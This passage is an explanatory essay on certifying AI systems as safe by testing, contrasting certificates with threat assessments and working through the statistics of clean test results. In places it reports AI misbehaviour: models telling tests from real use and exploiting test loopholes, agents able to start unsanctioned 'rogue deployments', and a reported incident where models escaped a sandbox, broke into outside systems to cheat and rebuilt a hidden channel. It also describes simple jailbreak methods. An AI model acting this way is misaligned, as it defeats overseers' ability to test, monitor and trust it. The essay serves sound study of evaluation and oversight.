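# Certifying the safety of AI systems by evaluation, and the limits of doing so

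## What it means to certify an AI system as safe

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements. In the United States, public agencies and private firms certify radio transmitters, meat and amusement rides. Since governments met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, several countries have set up institutes to test the most capable AI systems. Whether a good enough set of tests could let somebody certify such a system as safe depends partly on how developers make AI models and partly on what a certificate is.

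### How developers make a model, and why they have to test it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the usual training sequence. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer prepares the model for use through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards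 good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so testing is part of building a model as well as a final check.

The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, a web search tool, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Together, the model and this software make up the AI system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A certifier has to distinguish the model from the system, because a filter can stop the system from giving an answer that the model would otherwise produce.

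An engineer who designs a coffee pot knows which parts carry the current and can calculate how hot the handle will get, but an AI developer has no comparable design to work from. A large model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and what it has learned is spread across them, so researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Methods for examining a model's internals rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The training target is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a network may learn to predict the next word of a text when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product. Safety training added afterwards has unintended gaps, and researchers have bypassed it by putting a harmful request into the past tense or into a language that is rare in the training data.

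*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes design standards from performance standards. A design standard for a coffee pot might specify the thickness of the wire, while a performance standard would specify how hot the handle may get and how to measure it. Design standards are less useful for AI because few behaviours can be traced to a part of the design, so certification relies mostly on performance standards, which require tests. Training data is a partial exception, since filtering it can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats.

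### The terms

An *evaluation* is a planned procedure that gives an AI system tasks or prompts and scores what it does. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts evaluations by the property they measure. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it as far as they can. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do by default. Control evaluations test whether the safeguards around a model still work when the model acts to get around them. A model could score high on one of these and low on another. For instance, it might be able to write code for a cyberattack but almost never do so unprompted.

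A *benchmark* is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which lets two laboratories run it on two models and compare the scores. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a system do harm. Red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing, which a benchmark cannot do, but their results depend on who they are, what instructions they have and how long they spend.

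Both methods mostly examine the system's outputs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of what happens when people use those outputs. Uplift studies are of the second kind. Some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the researchers compare their results.

The terms used to certify something from test results predate AI safety certification and have official definitions. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish them in *Conformity assessment* (2020), which they confirmed as current in 2025. The umbrella term, *conformity assessment*, means the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is any stated need or expectation. Conformity assessment includes the following.

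| Term | Meaning | For a coffee pot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure | A laboratory measures the temperature of the handle |
| Audit | Obtaining information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand | An assessor goes through the factory's quality records |
| Declaration | A statement by the provider that the object meets the requirements | The manufacturer signs a form |
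| Certification | The same statement from a third party | An independent body issues a certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent | A national body approves the certifier |
| Surveillance | Repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid | The certifier buys pots from shops and tests them again |

In AI, the word *audit* can mean examining a system, or the company that makes it, against stated claims or standards.

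In this vocabulary, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the object being assessed. An outside firm that works on a developer's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party assessment. So even if its members are eminent, a red team that a developer hires and directs produces material for a declaration.

Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little damage, whose makers face legal penalties for selling faulty goods, or which can be taken off the market. The most capable AI models fit that description badly. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can't be recalled once copies are out. This is a fair reason to want a third party to certify such a model before release, though it remains a separate question whether the third party would have enough evidence to do so.

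### The chain from claim to decision

Certification starts with a claim about the object and a set of criteria for it. It then requires evidence, a judgement on whether the evidence meets the criteria, and a decision by a person or body with the authority to make one. A test supplies only the evidence. Carnahan and Phelps state that testing "does not include an attestation", their word for the formal statement at the end of the process.

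An assessor can't check the claim that an AI system is safe until someone specifies the version, the tools switched on, the users and the harms in question. ISO/IEC uses *verification* for confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and *validation* for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that a model refused 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests it was given. But people nearly always want a safety certificate to cover future behavior, such as whether the model will refuse such requests from the public, and an assessor can at most validate a claim of that kind.

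Criteria can go wrong by leaving something out. Carnahan and Phelps describe a safety standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, so a pot could pass every test and still burn the house down. With AI it is harder to know what the criteria need to cover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the government testing body's first year, reports that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area did not show how much the model could help in the others. The institute's remedy was to map the routes by which a model could lead to real harm, derive tests from the map, and fix in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Without that work, its staff wrote, they could not translate evaluation results into assessments of risk.

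Somebody also has to choose how much risk is acceptable, which measurement alone can't determine. AI companies often make this choice implicitly, through their policies and practices. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. When nobody can write a usable criterion, an assessor may do better to offer a threat assessment (a judgement of who or what could cause harm) than a certificate.

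The evidence also has to bear on the claim. ISO/IEC calls this check *review*, and it covers whether the tests were suitable and adequate as well as whether the object passed them. Review matters a great deal for dangerous abilities. Testers can't stage a biological attack to measure its risk, so they measure proxies, such as whether a model gives correct laboratory advice or shortens the time people need to plan. CSET cites an uplift study of attack planning in which differences in the participants' own expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. A reviewer could take that as reassuring about the model, or as a sign that the study was too noisy to detect the model's effect, and repeating the same test would not settle which reading is right. An assessor can set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion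 that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but someone still has to find the argument convincing.

The last step is deciding whether to release the system, and test results don't always settle that decision. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. Each company had to decide whether the safeguards made up for the uncertainty, and another company might have held its model back given the same results.

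A certifier's decision would carry more weight than a company's own, but less than many people assume. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate has legal force only if a law, a regulator or a contract gives it that force.

### Whether the science can support a certificate

In its first year, the AI Security Institute reported tests of four large language models from major companies and examined several other models before release. Its staff thought at the time that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", by which they meant giving confident assurances that a particular system is safe. The statement dates from before February 2025, when the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and may not reflect its current view.

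The same account helps explain why they held back. Automated tests were quick and broad, but the staff warned against basing strong claims on them alone. Expert red-teaming went deeper but cost more, and testers usually tried each scenario only once. Studies with human participants took too long to cover every domain. The institute was piloting a three-tier system to ration the effort. Automated tests would take a few days, worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of testing with more manual work, and further worrying results would lead to several weeks of intensive examination. This saves time only if the shorter tests catch what the longer ones would have found, which the staff listed as an open scientific question. They also said they were a long way from being able to claim that they could get nearly as much out of a model as a motivated user could.

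The institute's idea of certification is more demanding than ISO/IEC's. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a certificate states that an object meets specified requirements, however narrow. The institute's staff doubted that anyone could certify a system as *safe*. That doubt does not rule out certifying that a named version of a system kept its failures below some rate on a named test. Such a certificate would be accurate, but of limited use to someone who wants to know what will happen after release.

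According to the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid even *specific* harmful behaviours. Mature safety-critical industries, on the other hand, often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. So even if a certifier narrows the claim from "safe" to "will not do this one thing", they still cannot give that kind of assurance about the system's future behaviour.

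The Report traces this to an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. One reason is that many benchmarks measure something other than the ability they are named for. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark can miss what matters in use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a certifier who relied on the benchmarks would have passed both. Nor can any set of tests cover every way the public will use a general-purpose system, or every way it might fail.

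The Report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A laboratory can assume that the coffee pot it tests will behave like the one in a kitchen, but an AI assessor now has to produce evidence that a model will behave in use as it did in testing.

A safety certificate can also go out of date. Developers keep updating systems after release, and a system's abilities can grow without any change to its weights, since many models do better when allowed more computing power for each answer. Staff at the AI Security Institute proposed retesting a model whenever its developer makes a significant change, such as linking it to a new tool or letting customers train it further. They also proposed retesting when outsiders discover a new way to draw out a model's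 abilities or get round its safeguards, which can happen even if the developer has changed nothing.

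## Choosing between a certificate and a threat assessment

An assessor has to choose between certification and threat assessment before picking any tests. Certification establishes whether a system meets a stated criterion under stated conditions. A threat assessment examines what harm a capable adversary, or the system itself, could cause. The same test results can be used for both, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

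### A system that passes one and fails the other

Suppose a company wants a certificate for its public chat assistant, and the worry is that people will ask it how to make toxic chemicals. The certifier agrees to certify that the assistant gives usable instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests. The assistant's true harm rate, the share of these requests that produce usable instructions, is just under that limit, and the assistant passes.

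Now suppose somebody who wants to make one of these chemicals sends the assistant 1,000 requests, each with a 0.999 chance of getting nothing useful. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 50% after 693 attempts and about 95% after 3,000.

The certificate is still accurate. It describes what happens to a single request, but the attacker needs only one request in the batch to work. An assessor considering this attacker would probably fail the assistant.

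Real attempts would not be independent, so the true chance of success could be higher or lower than 63%. If the assistant fails only on a few odd phrasings, an attacker who keeps repeating the same words may get 1,000 refusals. An attacker who learns from each refusal could have a much higher chance. The attacker also has to recognise the one good answer among the bad ones, which a novice may not manage. So 63% is a rough guide to how much risk the certificate allows, but it is not a forecast of how often attackers would succeed.

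The company could respond by closing any account that sends 20 such requests. A single account would then have about a 2% chance of succeeding. But an attacker who opens 50 accounts could again make 1,000 attempts. Prompting the assistant can't show whether anybody would go to that trouble, because that depends on the people involved.

A system can also fail its certificate and pose little threat. Suppose the assistant gives usable instructions in 1 in 200 requests, but only for a chemical whose recipe is in any university library. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends measuring how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. By that measure, the library recipe adds little threat. People with usable instructions may also be unable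 to make the product. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself.

### How security and intelligence bodies assess threats

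In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) splits the probability of a successful attack into two factors. The threat is the probability that somebody attempts the attack, which depends on their intent and capability. The vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the chat assistant example, 63% is an estimate of vulnerability to one kind of attacker. If an assessor thought there was a 10% chance of such an attacker making an attempt this year, the probability of a successful attack would be about 6%. The certificate helps to estimate only the vulnerability.

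Estimating the first factor takes a different sort of evidence. *Terrorism threat levels*, a public explanation by MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, describes how analysts judge the threat from often fragmentary intelligence and what they know of terrorists' capabilities, intentions and likely timing. They express their conclusion as one of five levels, from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely in the near future). A level has no expiry date, but the analysts review it regularly.

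The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives a similar definition in its guidance for states that protect nuclear material, where a threat assessment describes the motivations, intentions and capabilities of potential adversaries, including insiders. Two of the agency's cautions apply well to AI. First, assessors should ignore existing defences when they judge an adversary's capabilities, because an operator might later remove those defences. For the chat assistant, this means asking what an attacker could get if the company switched off its output filter. Second, assessors should be wary of dismissing a highly capable adversary just because it seems to have no motive.

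The borrowed vocabulary fits AI imperfectly. NIST's glossary entry for *threat analysis* covers threats to a system or organisation, but the concern with AI is often that the system will harm other people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes this criticism and recommends a broader safety assessment that treats attackers as one type of hazard among several. An assessor who took that advice would start with the outcome of people being poisoned, then work back to the attackers, accidents and assistant behaviours that could cause it.

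| | Certificate | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named version of a system in a stated set-up | A harm, and whoever or whatever could cause it |
| Adversary | None, or one that the test plan fixes | Any plausible one, including one that adapts to defences |
| Time span | A stated period, or until the system changes | Usually the near future, with regular review |
| Evidence | Test results under a fixed scoring rule | Intelligence, past incidents, test results and knowledge of the defences |
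| Conclusion | The system meets the criterion or it doesn't | A judgement of likelihood, often in words |
| What would overturn it | A failed retest, a flaw in the test or a change to the system | A new attacker, motive, method or ability, even if the system is the same |

### When the AI system may be the adversary

If an AI model can act on its own, a threat assessment may have to include the model itself among the potential adversaries. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is an assessment of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR then asked whether AI agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without human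 knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed companies rather than a particular model, and its findings applied to a one-month window. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. These findings would be hard to turn into a pass or a fail, but a company can use them to decide where to put its effort.

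Motive is the hardest of the three to assess. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that researchers have no reliable way to measure what an AI system is disposed to do in novel situations. Testers can give a model what looks like a chance to cause harm undetected. If the model takes it, they learn that something is wrong with the model, but if it declines, it may have recognised the test. The IAEA's caution about capable adversaries with no visible motive seems right here. An assessor who can't establish the model's motives has to rely more on limits to its abilities and on the strength of the safeguards around it. Those limits are also hard to establish, because a model might be better at using its abilities than testers are at drawing them out.

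Threat assessors can at least use evidence from public use, which a certifier won't have before release. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and judged it "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the assessment and agreed overall, but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record offers much less reassurance about a model that waits to misbehave than about one that misbehaves whenever it can. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the general point that finite testing can't rule out an adversary that behaves normally until certification and acts afterwards.

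An incident in July 2026 illustrates how an AI adversary can adapt. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get information that helped them cheat. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. OpenAI could have retested the patched vulnerabilities and found them fixed without learning that agents would recreate the channel.

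### How to word a claim

If the assessor opts for a certificate, the next job is to write a claim that somebody else could check. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful answers" still leaves a lot of room for argument. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on assurance, includes among its basic concepts the property in question, the conditions, the consequences, and uncertainty and confidence. For the chat assistant, a full claim might read:

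> The certifier claims with 95% confidence that version 4.1 of the assistant will give usable instructions for making any of 12 listed toxic chemicals in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for such instructions. The claim covers requests that members of the public type in English on the company's website between 1 March and 31 August 2027, with the assistant's output filter and web search on and file uploads off.

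The certificate specifies the version and the tools because changing either can change the harm rate. Web search, for example, might fetch a recipe that the model would never have written by itself. The description of the users excludes business customers who reach the model through an API, perhaps without the filter. Because the certificate covers a stated period, the certifier is also making a claim about the future, which depends on the public's requests resembling the ones in the test. The certifier should therefore publish where the test requests came from.

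To define the harm, the certifier needs a scoring rule for "usable", such as a majority verdict from three chemists who read each answer separately. Otherwise two laboratories could report different rates for the same answers. The limit is a choice about acceptable risk, and converting it into a number of answers makes that risk clearer. If the public makes a million such requests over the six months, a rate just under the limit would produce nearly 1,000 usable answers.

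The 95% confidence figure means that if the true harm rate were above the limit, the certifier's procedure would pass the assistant at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the assistant is safe. Passing an assistant whose harm rate is above the limit would be a false certification, and making one less likely takes more test requests.

The choice of unit also matters. The claim above limits the rate per request, which is how the attacker with 1,000 attempts gets through. A claim about users would instead limit each person's overall chance of getting usable instructions, for instance to less than 1% for someone who sends up to 1,000 requests.

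A threat assessment needs wording that is just as specific. CSIS suggests stating the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources they already have, the bottleneck that the model removes, and how much faster, larger or better hidden the harm becomes. It also suggests stating which physical and human barriers remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. In the example, the actor might be an untrained person with internet access who lacks a reliable procedure. The assistant could supply one, but the person would still have to buy the ingredients and carry out the chemistry without being killed.

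### Declaring the assumptions

Even a well-worded claim depends on assumptions that the test itself doesn't check. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators who rely on evaluations should make developers list these assumptions publicly and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They name three for a model that already exists:

1. The evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm.
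2. The test tasks are good proxies, so that a system that fails them can't do the dangerous thing either.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the system's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the concern is human misuse. The evaluators would have to understand the routes to harm as well as attackers do, and might need advantages over them, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. When the concern is a system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart think the first is much harder to justify, and they don't see how anyone could currently justify the other two.

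Developers also use evaluations to predict whether *future* models will be dangerous. The usual method is to watch for precursor abilities, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This requires seven more assumptions:

1. The evaluators have covered the routes to harm open to the next models.
2. The test tasks are good measures of the precursor abilities.
3. A model can't acquire the dangerous ability without first acquiring the precursors.
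4. The evaluators have fully drawn out the precursor abilities.
5. The gap between precursor and danger, measured in computing power, is wide enough for evaluators to notice in time.
6. The evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
7. Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think only the sixth looks feasible without much qualification, provided that developers have to report honestly. They say that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the third or the fifth, and that forecasters don't yet have the track record to support the seventh.

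Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators should probably run tests even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, but that nobody should then use the results to argue that the system is safe. This addresses the objection that useful testing would stall if evaluators first had to prove that they had thought of every threat.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulation could halt development, and some deployments, if a developer supplies no list of assumptions or reviewers find its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, strictly applying the rule would stop work on the most advanced models. Whether that is a flaw or the intended result depends on how dangerous you think those models are. The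 rule could also weaken the incentive to test, because a developer would have less to gain from a good result.

The objection has little force against a narrow certificate. The chat assistant's certificate covers one existing version and one kind of misuse, so the seven assumptions about future models do not apply, and a competent certifier could probably set out the other three in a few pages. If reviewers rejected one of them, the certifier could narrow the claim to what the test directly showed.

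California already has a milder arrangement in its frontier AI law, SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. AI made striking advances in the year after the law passed, so disclosure evidently didn't halt development. But disclosure is a much lighter duty than having to satisfy a reviewer before continuing.

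### Which one to use

The main advantage of a certificate is that other people can use it. If two assistants take the same test, a buyer can compare them. Threat assessments are harder to compare, and METR deliberately avoided inviting salient comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. A certificate also gives the developer a number to beat and a reason to spend money on beating it. A regulator gets a clear rule, and a company that fails can check how the result was reached and dispute it. A threat assessment that relies on secret information is difficult to check or dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment* states that most of the agency's threat analysis is not public.

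In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Neither step ensures that the assessors will look at the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people.

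Threat assessment is the better tool against adversaries who adapt. Unlike natural hazards, adversaries may respond to a defence by waiting, picking another target, adding resources or changing their method, which DHS calls "threat shifting". If the company trains its assistant to refuse all 12 listed chemicals, an attacker can ask about a thirteenth or go to a competitor's assistant. DHS notes that shifting frequently takes the adversary no extra time or resources, as when drug dealers move a few blocks away from a police post. When it does, a defence that only diverts people can still be worth having. But the defence can also backfire by steering them towards a more damaging attack.

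Threat assessment also accounts better for rare catastrophes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that good average performance can conceal rare but severe failures, and that nuclear regulators don't judge safety by expected outcomes. Two assistants that each give a harmful answer to 1 in 2,000 requests would get the same certificate, even if one fails only on requests about tear gas and the other only on requests about nerve agents.

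Nuclear security combines the two approaches. Under the IAEA's guidance, the state first assesses the threats, and the authorities then write a "design basis threat", which describes the adversaries that a facility must be able to withstand. The operator designs its defences against attack scenarios based on this description, and the regulator evaluates the plan and decides whether to approve it. The threat assessment therefore supplies the standard for approval. Some AI developers do something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps how they could come about, and sets its thresholds by how far its AI would uniquely enable them.

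For the chat assistant, the threat assessor might decide to plan for an untrained attacker willing to send 1,000 requests. Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 1% chance that this person succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the limit has to be about 1 in 100,000 per request, a hundred times stricter than the company's original limit. A certifier could test for that, at much greater expense, or the company could make it harder for one person to send so many requests.

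A design basis also excludes some attackers. In the IAEA's scheme, the state is mainly responsible for handling adversaries too strong for an operator. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but might not match a nation state. A certificate for the assistant could reasonably exclude foreign intelligence services, as long as it states the exclusion and somebody else is dealing with them.

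The IAEA recommends this fuller process where a malicious act could have severe consequences, and allows simpler fixed rules elsewhere. It would also consider the fuller process for less severe consequences if there is a known intention to attack, a highly capable adversary whose intentions are unknown, or too much uncertainty to tell. For AI, a certificate alone seems adequate when failures are minor and nobody is trying to cause them, such as when a shop's AI assistant sometimes gives the wrong opening hours. When nobody can write a usable criterion, a threat assessment may be the only option. METR was in roughly this position with rogue deployments. The toxic chemicals case needs both, because the harm is severe, people may seek it out, and part of the risk can be measured.

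A certificate combined with a threat assessment may need revising when the threat changes, even if the assistant hasn't. For example, the IAEA suggests reviewing nuclear threat assessments every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a significant event. METR expected the agents it assessed to become more dangerous within months, and tentatively planned to repeat its exercise before the end of the same year.

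## Calculating how much a clean test result proves

The certifier of the chat assistant wants at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant that gives usable instructions in response to more than 1 in 1,000 requests. A test result is clean if none of the test requests produces usable instructions. The certifier can calculate how much a clean result would prove before sending any requests, and the answer depends largely on how many are sent.

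### The chance of a clean result

If the assistant's true harm rate is *p*, each request has a chance of 1 − *p* of producing nothing usable. If the requests are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the odds of another, these chances multiply, and the chance that *n* requests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gave the attacker with 1,000 requests a 37% chance of getting nothing. Here it gives the chance that a certifier gets nothing from *n* test requests and therefore issues a certificate.

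AdvBench, a popular public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, chance of a clean result on a test of that size. A certifier who relied on such a test would therefore pass an assistant right at the limit more often than not. The test is much better at catching an assistant that fails 1 time in 100, which has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result.

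To find out how many requests would bring false certification down to 5%, the certifier sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the answer is 2,995 requests. An assistant with a higher rate would be less likely to pass them all, so 2,995 clean results support the certificate's 95% confidence, provided that the requests are independent and resemble the ones the public will send.

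The certifier can also start from a clean result and calculate which harm rates it rules out. Solving the same equation for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 520 clean requests, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 520, or about 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or 1 in 174, which is almost six times the rate that the certificate allows.

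Requiring zero failures often rejects good assistants. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing a test of 2,995 requests. To have a 95% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000. The certifier can allow some failures if the test is longer. With one failure allowed, keeping the chance of false certification to 5% takes 4,742 requests. To give the assistant at half the limit an 80% chance of passing, the certifier would have to send about 19,400 requests and allow up to 12 failures.

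Retesting also gives an assistant more chances to pass by luck. An assistant right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the company had it retested 14 times with fresh requests, without improving it, it would have about a 51% chance of passing at least once. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts or make each new attempt harder to pass.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

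The false certification rate covers only the case where the assistant is unsafe. To judge how strongly a clean result supports safety, the certifier also needs to know how often a safe assistant would produce one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the two using a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its chance if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours safety.

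Kaur sets the safe system's harm rate at half the unsafe system's, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. An unsafe system with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has the 59.4% chance calculated above of a clean result on 520 prompts, and a safe one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77. If the certifier initially thought the two systems equally likely, the clean result would lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

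After 2,995 clean requests, the ratio is about 0.22, and the same certifier should still give the unsafe rate a probability of about 18%. A test with 95% confidence can therefore leave much more than 5% doubt. The amount depends on which alternative the unsafe rate is compared with. If the only alternative were an assistant that never fails, the ratio would be 0.05 and the remaining doubt just under 5%. The doubt is larger here because an assistant at the limit is much harder to tell from one that fails half as often than from one that never fails.

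Kaur uses these formulas to calculate how many clean, independent trials a tester needs for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some upper limit, with 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the system is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
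| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row needs no minimum because even a small clean test rules out some rates, though perhaps only very high ones. With 520 prompts, a developer worried about a rate of 1 in 100 can claim a tenfold fall in the odds. A developer worried about a rate of 1 in 10,000 can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 174, and Kaur thinks the developer should say this instead of reporting that no harmful outputs appeared. The fall in the odds that a certifier should demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what the certifier believed before the test.

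The last column applies to the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, which the threat assessor needed to protect against an attacker with 1,000 attempts. The certifier would need about 300,000 clean answers. If three chemists each spent two minutes on every answer, they would need about 30,000 hours in total, compared with 300 hours for the original limit.

### The rate below which testing is unaffordable

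If the tester can afford at most N trials, there is a harm rate below which even a perfect result won't shift the odds as far as the tester wants. Kaur gives it as approximately:

p = −ln τ ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

Here τ is the likelihood ratio the tester wants to reach, and r is the safe system's harm rate divided by the unsafe system's. With 100,000 trials and r at one half, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for halving the odds and about 1 in 22,000 for reducing them tenfold.

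The budget of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a tester who could run a million would lower the boundary by a factor of ten. The failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. If the chemists counted every answer that got most of the way to a recipe, they would find more failures, and the higher rate might be detectable with a feasible number of trials. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below the boundary, because estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are disputed and researchers have measured few of them. But where a developer suspects that a rate is that low, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

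Kaur also asks when a single failure carries more weight than a clean result. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight when the unsafe rate under consideration is about 1 in 750. For lower rates, the single failure matters more. At 1 in 1,000, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.3, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. At 1 in 100,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure almost doubles them. This break-even rate falls as the test gets longer, and with 100,000 prompts it is about 1 in 144,000.

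Above the crossing point, Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence, which is correct but easy to misread. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100 and the safe rate is 1 in 200, 520 prompts should produce about five failures from the unsafe system and between two and three from the safe one. A single failure is fewer than expected from either, so it is also evidence of safety, though weaker than a clean result. With 520 prompts and a safe rate half the unsafe rate, a single failure is evidence of safety whenever the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 375. Kaur's result therefore gives a developer no reason to think that a clean run on one benchmark cancels out a failure found elsewhere.

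A failure can also show that the system is able to produce the harmful answer, provided someone reproduces the answer and rules out a scoring error. A clean result leaves open whether the system can produce it, and when the harm is rare, a system that can is almost as likely to pass the test as one that can't.

### Stopping early and making several claims

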